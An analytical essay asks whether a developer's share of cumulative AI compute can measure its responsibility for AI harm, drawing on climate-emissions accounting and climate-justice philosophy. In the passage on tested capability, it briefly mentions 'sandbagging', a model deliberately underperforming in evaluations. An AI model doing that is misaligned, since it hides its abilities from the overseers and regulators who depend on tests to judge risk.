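If chip sales levelled off, annual computation would keep rising, because new chips would add to the old ones until old chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived. Suppose chip deliveries had grown 2.5-fold a year and then stayed flat for ten years, with no chips retired. Computation would still have risen every year, and the latest year would account for about 16% of all computation performed.

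### Weighting by effective compute

An operation today contributes more to a model's capability than one in 2020 did, because developers now have better algorithms and training data. Epoch AI's article on software progress defines the efficiency gain as the factor by which newer methods reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain.

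If raw compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and the latest year makes up 1 − 1/15, or about 93%, of the cumulative total. The newcomer that matches an incumbent for a year then has 48% of their joint total, compared with 44% when only raw compute is counted. If the world total grows at the same fifteenfold rate, the share of the developer that stops adding compute drops from 50% to about 3% after one year.

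Estimates of the efficiency gain vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year, including one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates 16- to 60-fold for developers catching up with capabilities that others have already reached.

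With raw compute growing fivefold each year, the latest year's share is 90% if efficiency doubles each year, 98% if it grows tenfold and 99.6% if it grows fiftyfold. Uncertainty about efficiency growth therefore barely affects the latest year's share, but it strongly affects how much older compute counts. If efficiency triples each year, an operation performed five years ago has 1/243 of the weight of one performed today. If efficiency grows tenfold, it has 1/100,000 of the weight, which in practice removes early developers from the account.

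There are also reasons to doubt that a single weight per year makes sense:

- **The gain depends on the size of the training run.** Epoch AI's article describes an experiment that compared a modern Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The same year's progress would therefore require different weights for small and large runs.
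- **Developers differ.** Some have better algorithms and data than others in the same year, and outsiders can't observe most of this.
- **Old compute helped produce the new methods.** Developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments. Weighting by effective compute gives those experiments almost no weight, and gives full weight to later runs that benefit from what the experiments found.

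Carbon accounts need no such correction for improving technology. A more efficient power station generates more electricity per tonne of carbon dioxide, but each tonne still warms the planet by the same amount.

The choice of unit matters for inference too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. At those rates, the latest year would account for 78% of the total measured by agent capacity and 62% measured by computing capacity.

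### When the two shares would separate

For AI, stock and flow shares would diverge if growth slowed for several years and the division of computation among developers or countries then changed. Slower growth would not be enough alone, because if each developer's share of the flow stayed constant, its share of the stock would settle at the same level. A change in the division would not be enough alone either, because during rapid growth the stock soon reflects any change in who is computing.

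There are several reasons to expect slower growth, though most would leave g well above 1. Part of the growth in training compute has come from training runs getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because developers would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms, and it expects the largest runs to reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year, and the latest year would still make up 72% of the cumulative total.

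Limits on spending could slow growth further. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of its chips. Once they can no longer increase that share, keeping up fourfold growth would require the industry's annual spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

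Even if spending on chips stopped growing, the capacity added each year would keep rising because chips are improving. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued, the latest year's chips would make up 47% of all capacity ever delivered after one year of flat spending and 38% after three, before settling at about 33%. Their share would fall much below a third only if spending shrank or chips improved more slowly.

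The easiest sign to check is whether the cumulative total still doubles within a year. If it does, at least half of it is new. The total for chips tripled in 2025, so growth would have to slow a good deal more before old deliveries outweighed a year's new ones. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Several quarters of slow growth after Rubin chips begin shipping in volume would be much stronger evidence. A slowdown should appear in chip sales before it appears in computation, because chips take time to install and then run for years.

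The remaining evidence would have to come from individual developers. If other large developers disclosed their power capacity year by year, as OpenAI has, analysts could directly compare each developer's latest flow with its total. After ten years of constant annual flows, a developer with 25% of both the stock and the flow could double its flow share to 50% and still have only 27% of the stock a year later.

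## Whether total compute tracks harm from AI

A developer's share of cumulative compute can measure its responsibility for harm only if more compute tends to mean more harm. More carbon dioxide does tend to mean more harm, because its warming persists, a tonne from any source has the same effect, contributions add up and the order of emission hardly matters. Compute has these properties only partly, to an extent that depends largely on what developers do with the models they train.

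### Persistence

Apart from waste heat, a computation leaves behind only its results. Inference produces an answer, which most users read once. Training produces weights, the parameter values that make up a model, and the developer can keep them private, delete them or publish them. Nobody can use a private model after its developer retires it, but published weights can't be recalled, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks then spread across borders and that a published model's safeguards are fairly easy to remove.

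Suppose two developers each train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. One keeps its model private and shuts it down after two years, while the other publishes the weights. Their contributions to cumulative compute stay equal, even though people can still use the published model after the private one is shut down.

A private model can still have lasting effects through the methods its developer publishes and the staff who learn from building it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate that reaching a given test score took 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024, because of techniques that spread across the field. A published technique can become more influential for years as more developers adopt it, even as the compute used in the original experiments becomes a negligible share of the world total.

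Published weights remain available, but they may stop adding harm once a better open-weight model is released, because a criminal then has little reason to use the old one. In this respect, open weights fall somewhere between carbon dioxide and methane. Whether the harm fades has little effect on developers' shares of total compute at present, because compute is growing fivefold a year and the latest two years make up 96% of the total. It would matter much more if growth slowed.

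### Interchangeable units

The amount of arithmetic in a FLOP varies somewhat with numerical precision. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit can record up to twice as many operations on the same chips without a corresponding improvement in the model. Compute estimates also depend on the method used. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) compared estimates based on hardware with estimates based on model size and training data, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Common accounting rules could remove most of these inconsistencies.

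The same number of operations can also achieve very different results. Mertens and colleagues compared the training compute of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Even after accounting for company and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. Giving later operations more weight to reflect better algorithms wouldn't remove this difference, because it exists between models that one company released in the same period. The equivalent for carbon would be a tonne of carbon dioxide from one power station causing 41 times as much warming as a tonne from another.

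### Additivity

A hundred training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP add as much to total compute as one run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but they do not produce the same capability. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer (the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). A hundredfold increase adds 1.58, so if the small models each answer half the questions correctly, the large one should answer about 83% correctly. Pooling the small models' answers would close the gap only if the models tended to make different mistakes. Erben and colleagues note that when developers merge two separately trained models, the compute adds up but the capabilities do not increase in proportion.

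Some abilities also appear abruptly as models get larger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A hundred training runs of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP each would have used the same total compute and probably produced no model that could do arithmetic. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. According to the article, though, all-or-nothing results are often what matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

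Many small runs can also be more dangerous than one large run if the small models are capable enough to do serious damage. Suppose each developer has an independent 1% chance of releasing its model without safeguards. With a hundred developers, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. If only the large model is capable of serious damage, the single large run is riskier.

Two groups of developers can have the same total compute and impose very different risks. This is a more serious problem than the curved relation between warming and damage, because the methods for dividing climate damage can handle a curve but need damage to depend on the total.

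### Order

The risk that a new model adds depends on what people can already use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines marginal risk as the risk that a model's release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Suppose developer A releases a model that makes a certain kind of cyberattack easy, and a year later B uses the same amount of compute to release an equally capable model. A's model may add a lot of risk, while B's may add almost none. Competitors also learn from A's success what is possible, and have a reason to hurry.

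The first developer to reach a capability can also reduce the risk by using its lead to prepare others. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, generally available. Fortune (2026) reported that the company gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft for defensive security work, and to roughly 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software. If these organizations find and fix enough weaknesses before attackers have a similar model, the total risk may be lower than if a less careful developer had built one first.

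The first developer to reach a capability usually needs more compute than those that follow. Based on the range of efficiency estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026), a developer that reaches it a year later could need anywhere from a third to a sixtieth as much. A cumulative account would therefore assign the first developer a larger share of responsibility, as it should if that developer imposed the larger risk. However, the size of the difference would depend on how fast algorithms had improved, which has no fixed relation to how dangerous the two releases were.

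Marginal risk can also understate a developer's responsibility. If two developers release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can truthfully say that its own model added almost no risk. If one developer releases a model three months before another would have reached the same capability, a "but for" test attributes only three months of harm to the first. Carbon dioxide emitters can't make this excuse, because a second tonne warms the planet about as much as the first.

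### How computation leads to harm

Heim and Koessler break the link between compute and risk into steps. More training compute usually lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually improves its capabilities, and greater capabilities usually increase its risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so the link weakens with each step. If each correlation were 0.8 and each step affected only the next, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Compute would then explain about a quarter of the variation in risk between models. Nobody has measured the real correlation, since there is no agreed way to measure risk.

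It is unclear whether more compute increases or reduces some harms. A more capable model can do more damage when it fails, and people rely on it for more important tasks, but it also makes fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler say no data exist to show which effect is larger.

The harm also depends on decisions that developers and users make after training. A developer can teach its model to refuse dangerous requests, check who its customers are, or publish the weights and give up control over how the model is used. Two companies can run the same open-weight model for the same number of operations, one to tutor children and the other to defraud pensioners. Heim and Koessler list social conditions that also matter, such as how many people are willing and able to misuse AI, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with emergencies.

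Some computation reduces harm from AI. When a bank uses Mythos Preview to find and repair a security flaw, that computation directly reduces the danger from other models, yet a cumulative total would still include it. Exempting it, like exempting safety research, would require someone to judge what each operation was for.

The worst harms feared from AI have not happened, so there is no damage yet to divide among developers. *Beyond the Binary*, published in February 2026, reports that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not occurred, but warns that this is not evidence that they are safe. Climate researchers can check their estimates of national contributions against warming that has already happened. For a possible AI catastrophe, researchers can only divide the risk, meaning the probability of the harm combined with its severity, and nobody can check their estimates.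 If a catastrophe does happen, it may have a specific origin, such as one model or one leak. Investigators would start there and have little use for a list of every developer's lifetime compute.

### The case for compute

The best argument for compute is that it is practical to measure and gives some indication of capability. A developer can estimate how much it will need before training begins, and cloud companies can verify the amount without seeing the code or data. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a score on a particular test, because a developer using a given method cannot easily reduce compute without weakening the model. Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at about $7 million and a 10²⁶ FLOP run at about $70 million, so rules based on compute mostly affect developers who can afford to comply.

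Mertens and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that compute predicts capability. They attribute 80–90% of performance differences among the best models to training compute. The top-scoring model in the last part of their data used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the top-scoring model in the first part, and this increase alone could account for its higher score. Among all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation. Compute is therefore a much better guide to which developers are in the lead than to how the others rank. The result for the best models also depends on only a few models and on data that end in March 2025.

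This is a good reason to use compute to decide which models to examine. If a harmless model exceeds a threshold, the developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation, and the evaluation reveals the mistake. If compute were used to set damages, no later step would correct a mistake. Heim and Koessler themselves say that tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm, should not depend on compute thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests a more modest role in court, where heavy use of compute could count as a sign that the developer should have foreseen the harm.

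### Why compute has become a weaker proxy

Several developments have weakened the link between training compute and capability. One is better post-training, the work a developer does on a model after its main training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new methods for teaching models to reason cut the compute needed in the main run about tenfold for the same performance. In its illustrative example, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training needs $20 million of main training instead of the $200 million needed before. These methods helped GPT-5 outperform the larger GPT-4.5 on many tasks. Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again once developers learned to use the new methods at full scale, so part of this weakening may be temporary.

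GPT-4.5 disappointed OpenAI, according to Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, he said he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

Developers can also improve results by spending more compute on each answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb:

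effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute would have 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8 effective orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute, so it would perform almost like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The gains are largest for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and Ord notes that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point.

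A cumulative total that includes inference would count these extra operations, but someone could use a great deal of inference to solve one dangerous problem and hardly change the total. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an ordinary exchange with a large model takes a little under 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand times that is under 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run.

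Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, weakens the proxy further. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says that distillation "decouples" a model's capabilities from the original training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) excludes distilled models from its study of compute and capability because the compute used in their final training runs may not reflect everything that went into them.

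Small models have also improved through better methods and data. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute needed to reach a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after specialized training that took only about 2% more compute. They caution that such models seem less flexible than larger ones, so progress on a single test may exaggerate how much a small model can do.

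Open-weight models then make recent capabilities available to almost anyone. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how far they lag behind closed models. It takes the best open-weight model's score on an index of several benchmarks and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

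The delay depends on the test. On its own index, Epoch AI finds an average delay of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a delay of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train for public questions, so Raschka's figure of three months may underestimate the delay on unfamiliar tasks. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

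*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that this gap will shrink because each increase in compute improves a model less than the previous one did. Even companies that expand their training runs much faster than everyone else would end up with little advantage. This prediction is theoretical but compatible with the finding that compute determines who leads. A developer may need enormous amounts of compute to stay a few months ahead, while people with very little compute can soon do almost everything its model could.

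### Other measures for other harms

"Harm from AI" covers too many kinds of harm for one measure to suit them all. If a measure of contribution is necessary, it makes more sense to choose one for each kind.

| Harm | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice in everyday use | Number of users, or inference compute | Neither shows how often the advice is bad |
| Lost jobs, or too much economic power in a few companies | Revenue | Free models can replace workers while earning nothing |
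| Help with cyberattacks or weapons | Tested capability, together with safeguards and access | Tests can miss abilities, and models can hide them |
| Injury to identifiable people | Recorded incidents | Many go unreported, and honest reporting makes a developer look worse |
| Electricity use by data centers | Electricity, or total compute | Newer chips perform more operations per unit of electricity |

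Inference compute tracks harms that grow with use better than training compute does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that inference for a widely used model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. But when a model's weights are public, its developer's inference total leaves out use on machines run by others. Demand for Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeded the company's computing capacity within three days of the model's unveiling in July 2026. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how publishing the weights would let other organizations run the model on their own machines. Much of its use would then not appear in Moonshot's inference total.

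Tested capability is the measure closest to what people worry about with weapons and cyberattacks, but regulators can measure it only after training. The result depends on how testers phrase their questions and how hard they try to draw out the model's abilities. Erben and colleagues also warn of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Tests show only what a model could do, and a highly capable model behind good safeguards may cause less harm than a mediocre one that anyone can download.

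Total compute tracks electricity use better than it tracks any other harm from AI. Chips use electricity whenever they run, regardless of the computation's purpose, decisions about release, or users' intentions. Even so, metering the electricity would be more accurate than estimating it from a count of operations.

### Two hard cases

Suppose company L trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and never releases it. L would have a very large share of training compute but no share of users or recorded incidents. It would owe nothing toward past damage, because the model has caused none. It might still owe something toward insurance against future damage, since someone could steal the weights or the model might do harm inside the company. What L owed would depend on its security and how it used the model, which have little to do with training compute.

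A developer can release a model to only some users. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the latest version of Mythos is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. Suppose that L likewise gives a few approved partners access to its model. One of them, company S, secretly saves the model's answers, uses them to train a small model with 10²³ FLOP, and publishes its weights without safeguards. A criminal downloads the small model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers.

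| Measure | L | S |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 99.99% of the two companies' total | 0.01% |
| Tested capability | Very high | Lower, but enough for the attack |
| Users | A few approved partners | Unknown, because anyone can download the model |
| Recorded incidents | None directly | The attack on the hospital |

Dividing the hospital's losses in proportion to training compute would assign almost all of them to L, although S broke the rules and published the model. Counting L's training run toward S's total as well would make their shares nearly equal, but it would count the same operations twice.

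The "but for" test does not distinguish between the companies either, because the criminal would have had nothing to download if L had not built the model that S copied, or if S had not published its copy. The obvious difference is that L restricted access, while S abused its access and released a dangerous model. If L had ignored signs that S was saving answers in bulk, L would deserve more of the blame, even though its compute would be the same.

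If L had made and published the small model itself, judging responsibility by compute would identify the right company, but only by coincidence, because L's share would have been just as large if it had added safeguards that prevented the attack or had never published the model.

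## Moral arguments from past contribution to present duty

Even a perfect measure of who caused a harm would not settle who should pay for it. Suppose a washing machine hose bursts and floods the apartment below. The owner caused the damage by running the machine, but may have maintained it properly and deserve no blame. Many people would still expect the owner to pay to repair the neighbor's ceiling.

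Causal contribution is a fact about what produced a harm, blame is a judgment about how someone behaved, and liability is a decision about who bears the cost. An insurer can be liable for a fire it did not cause, and a man who leaves a candle burning beside the curtains deserves some blame even if nothing catches fire. People who cite a country's share of past emissions often infer liability directly from contribution, and their opponents often answer that nobody was to blame. Both sides need a further argument about who should bear the cost.

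*Climate Justice and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (Caney, 2024) also distinguishes a duty to pay from a duty to act. A central bank may have a duty to steer money toward renewable energy without having a duty to bear the cost. Likewise, a safety regulator may have a duty to inspect AI developers but owe nothing toward the damage from an accident.

Philosophers have defended four main grounds for making someone pay for climate change: they contributed to it, they gained from it, they used more than a fair share of the atmosphere, or they can afford to pay. Only the last ground does not depend on what happened in the past.

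### Contributor pays

Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) starts from the rule parents teach their children that they should clean up their own mess. The rule discourages people from making messes that do more harm than good. Shue also thinks it is fair, because someone who keeps the benefits of an activity and leaves others with the costs gets richer at their expense and without their consent. The others may then demand that the offender take on extra burdens in future that are at least as large as the unfair advantage already taken.

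Shue measures this debt by the advantage gained rather than the tonnes emitted, so a country's share of the debt may differ from its share of cumulative emissions. Neumayer (2000), in *In defense of historical accountability for greenhouse gas emissions*, ties the debt more closely to emissions. He argues that ignoring past emissions means ignoring the physics, because warming depends on the cumulative total.

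*Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (Caney, 2005) describes two versions of the polluter-pays principle. In the "micro" version, someone who causes a particular piece of pollution pays for the damage it does. In the "macro" version, polluters jointly pay for their combined damage, in proportion to how much each has polluted. Climate change needs the macro version because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station's carbon dioxide.

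For AI, the micro version will often be enough, because investigators may be able to trace an injury to one model. The macro version would matter for harms that nobody can trace to one model, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online. Applying it would require a measure of each developer's contribution, and total compute is a poor measure for most harms.

Emissions may also be too narrow a measure of contribution to climate change. In his 2024 article, Caney argues that a company that blocks renewable energy, or a planner who designs a city that people can't cross without a car, also contributes to it. Similarly, a company that trained no AI models but lobbied successfully against safety rules might contribute more to a later disaster than a small developer does, even though its share of cumulative compute would be zero.

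Some people object that poor countries have also benefited from industrialization, through medicines and technologies they could not have developed as soon by themselves. Shue replies that poor countries have mostly had to pay for those benefits, often by going into debt. Neumayer would accept a small discount for them. The objection is stronger for AI, because many people use it for free and anyone can download an open-weight model. But benefiting one person doesn't compensate another for harm. For example, giving a student in Kenya a free AI tutor doesn't compensate a hospital in Ohio that has lost its records in a cyberattack.

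### Contributors who could not have known

A Victorian factory owner could not have known that carbon dioxide would cause dangerous warming. Philosophers call this excusable ignorance, the subject of Bell's *Global Climate Justice, Historical Emissions and Excusable Ignorance* (2011).

Shue thinks the objection confuses punishment with responsibility. It would be unfair to punish the factory owner, say by demanding double or triple damages, but it would not be unfair to ask the owner to pay for the actual damage. If one group could create problems and expect another to deal with them, the second group would in effect be the first group's servants.

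Neumayer adds that in almost every legal system, ignorance doesn't remove liability. This claim is too broad, because although ignorance of the law is seldom an excuse, a negligence claim usually fails if a careful person could not have foreseen the harm.

Caney doubts that the difference between punishment and payment matters so much. If it is unfair to punish people for what they could not have known, it may also be unfair to give them a large bill, and Shue's argument is based only on the victims' interests. But if the contributor is excused, the cost stays with the victims, who are just as innocent, unless someone else pays it. Caney would have the richest people pay.

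*Moral Responsibility for Climate Change Loss and Damage* (2020) takes an intermediate position, arguing that past emitters owe symbolic reparation even if they were not culpable. Symbolic reparation would address losses that are hard to express in money, such as damage to a community's self-respect.

The usual cutoff for this excuse is 1990, though Neumayer suggests the mid-1980s. A single date for everyone is too generous to some emitters, because some companies knew of the problem earlier. Caney cites historical research showing that the oil companies Total and ExxonMobil knew of it in the 1970s. In 1965 the president of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, told its annual meeting about a government report that warned of dangerous climate change.

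The excuse of ignorance covers much less of AI's history than of the history of emissions. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before co-founding OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies went on to train much larger models. Governments had notice by November 2023, when the United States, China and more than 20 other countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged AI's potential for catastrophic harm.

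If AI computation has grown at least 2.5-fold a year, no more than about 4% of the total up to December 2026 was done before the May 2023 statement. By comparison, about 42% of the fossil carbon dioxide emitted since 1850 came before 1990.

Being warned of a possible harm is different from knowing of an actual one. A developer that expected cyberattacks might have had no reason to foresee a different kind of harm. Experts also disagreed about the risks, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed fears of extinction. Climate scientists had established by 1990 that greenhouse gases warm the planet, while AI researchers still dispute how likely the worst outcomes are.

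One answer is that a serious but uncertain danger creates a duty to take precautions. Caney mentions a similar argument about emitters before 1990, and says its force depends on when a duty of precaution begins. On this view, AI developers would be liable if they failed to do what a careful company would have done given the evidence. This test is better than one based on what each company said in public, because a company would stop publishing warnings if it expected them to make it liable.

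### Dead emitters and continuing states

The people who ran factories in 1900 are dead and cannot pay for the damage their emissions caused. Charging their descendants would violate the principle that the polluter pays, and charging today's polluters for that damage as well as their own would make them pay for more than they caused.

A common reply is that the polluter is a country that still exists. Britain emitted carbon dioxide in 1850, for example, and it can still pay. The political philosopher John Rawls reasoned about nations in a similar way. He compared a society that industrializes with one that chooses a slower, pastoral life, and concluded that each people should take responsibility for its own choice.

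Caney objects that a country can only pay with its citizens' money. Some of those citizens' ancestors may have opposed the policies, and none of today's citizens voted on them. He imagines two families, one that sent a son to Eton several generations ago and one that sent a son to an ordinary school. He thinks it would be bizarre to give the first family's descendant a worse education now to even things out.

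Shue accepts that nobody should pay for the acts of a complete stranger, but doesn't think earlier generations of one's own society are strangers. A child born in Belgium in 1975 could expect better medical care, food and schooling than one born in Bangladesh that year, largely because Belgium had industrialized. People in a rich society belong to economic structures that outlast them, and through those structures they inherit burdens as well as benefits.

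National debt offers some support for the idea that citizens can inherit obligations from earlier generations. Citizens repay bonds that their governments issued before they were born, and few consider the whole practice unjust. But they also inherit the roads and schools that the borrowing paid for. Heirs usually have to pay a dead parent's debts only out of the estate, and a similar limit for countries would make present citizens liable for no more than they had inherited. Their duty would then be based largely on how they had benefited from the past.

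In his 2024 article, Caney remains skeptical of collective liability but asks what it would require. Citizens might share responsibility for a state's energy policy if all of the following were true:

- Every citizen had a meaningful chance to influence the policy.
- They could do so on equal terms.
- Companies did not determine it.
- Nobody misled or manipulated the voters.
- The state served everyone's interests impartially.

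These conditions ensure that the citizens made the decision together, but they are so demanding that perhaps no state has ever met them. If so, citizens would never have to pay for anything their state had done, including an unjust war. It seems more reasonable to let their liability rise with their control over the government.

The law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach reject the whole approach in *Climate Change Justice* (2010). They argue that corrective justice, which requires a wrongdoer to repair the harm done to a victim, doesn't fit relations between nations over climate change, because many emitters were not at fault, many are dead, and the taxpayers who would have to pay are different people. Rich countries may have good reason to help poor ones, but in their view this would be redistributing wealth, not repaying a debt. Their objection is much weaker for recent emissions,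 and weaker still for companies that knew their emissions were harmful.

A company can outlive the people who ran it. The philosopher Axel Gosseries generally opposes charging people for the emissions of earlier generations, but he accepts that courts could sometimes hold companies liable for old conduct. In *Past emissions and distributive climate duties*, Gosseries (2024) argues that companies will behave better today if they expect to be held liable later. He doesn't think this makes present managers blameworthy for what their predecessors did.

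AI developers are easier to hold responsible than early emitters or their descendants. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, and many of the people who decided to train their models still work in the industry. Holding such a company responsible for a model it trained two years ago doesn't require a theory of inherited guilt. New shareholders also have little reason to complain if the risk of a claim was public when they bought their shares, because the price should have reflected it.

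For AI, the bankruptcy of a responsible developer is a more serious problem than the death of the people responsible. A developer could release a dangerous model and then fail, leaving little money for the victims. Mandatory insurance would deal with this better than a charge on other developers, because it would collect the money before the harm occurred.

### Beneficiary pays

If the polluter is dead or blameless, perhaps those who gained from the pollution should pay. Gosseries, in *Historical Emissions and Free-Riding* (2004), argued that descendants are not responsible for their ancestors' emissions but may be free-riders, people who enjoy a benefit while leaving its burdens to others. Page, in *Give it up for climate change* (2012), defended the view that the states that have gained most from the activities that cause climate change should pay most. He called the best version of this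 view the "unjust enrichment" principle.

Gosseries later became more doubtful. In *Nations, Generations and Climate Justice* (2014), he found it difficult to assign responsibility to descendants even on the free-riding approach, and his 2024 article gives priority to distributing present burdens fairly.

Some evidence suggests that past emissions and present wealth are correlated. Neumayer cites a 1992 study of 11 world regions in which per-person contributions to the rise in carbon dioxide explained two-thirds of the variation in income per person. The correlation doesn't show how much of the income came from burning fossil fuels, since good government or education could have raised both income and emissions.

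Caney raises another difficulty, based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's "non-identity problem". Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive, and the Industrial Revolution changed that timing for almost everyone. Without it, the people now living in Britain would not exist, so it can't have made them better off than they would otherwise have been. A defender could say that industrialization benefited Britain as a country, which would have existed anyway. But this returns to the collective view that Caney finds unfair, and the philosopher Thomas Schwartz replied that benefits to a collective matter morally only if they benefit individuals.

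The non-identity problem hardly arises for AI. Nearly everyone who has profited from AI was alive before the boom began, so it makes sense to ask how much poorer an investor would have been without the boom.

Another objection is that an innocent beneficiary is merely lucky. Duus-Otterstrom (2024), in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, answers with a story about three café owners. Andrew wants to impress Clare, so he spreads a false rumor that Betty's café has rats, and Betty's customers move to Clare's. Dave's café gains just as many customers because lightning has made a tree outside it unusually beautiful. Clare and Dave are both innocent, but Clare seems to have a special reason to help Betty, because Andrew's plan succeeds if Clare keeps the extra money.

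Gosseries replies with two variations on the story. In one, Andrew meant to help Dave and the customers went to Clare by accident. In the other, he only wanted to hurt Betty. Andrew did not intend Clare's gain in either case, so the argument gives her no more reason to pay than Dave has. This limits the argument's use for climate change, since past emitters rarely meant to enrich a particular group of descendants. The variations may also show that the argument puts too much weight on Andrew's motives, because Clare has Betty's customers in every version and many people would think that reason enough for her to help.

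AI companies do intend to benefit particular people, namely their investors and customers, so even the narrow version of the principle could apply to them. But it applies only if the act that produced the benefit was unjust. Someone who made money from a carelessly released model might owe its victims something, but that doesn't mean everyone who has profited from AI owes something for every operation.

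Total compute is also a bad measure of who has gained from AI. Chip companies have made enormous profits from computation that other companies performed. Many of the gains go to users, in amounts too small and scattered to bill. A tax on profits would follow the principle that those who benefit should pay much more closely than a charge on past compute would.

### Overuse of a fair share

If everyone has a claim to part of the carbon budget, a country that has used more than its share owes something to those who have used less. Hickel's count of emissions beyond an equal share rests on this idea, which doesn't depend on blame. If a child eats three-quarters of a cake without knowing it was meant for two, the other child should still get the rest.

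Neumayer turns the idea into a formula for a country's "historical emission debt":

debt = sum over all years of (the country's emissions − its share of world population × world emissions)

He counts only the part of each year's emissions that is still in the atmosphere. This example leaves out that adjustment and returns to the two countries from the beginning, where A has emitted 24 in total and B has emitted 16. If their populations have always been equal, each had a fair share of 20, so A has a debt of 4 and B a credit of 4. Suppose they agree to limit their combined emissions next year to 10 and to settle the debt over four years. An equal split would give each country 5, but A gives up 1 to B as the first year's repayment, so A's allowance is 4 and B's is 6.

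The result depends heavily on population. If A had a quarter of the people, its fair share would have been 10 and its debt would be 14. Its allowance for next year would be 2.5 minus 3.5, or −1. A would have to stop emitting and also buy one unit from B.

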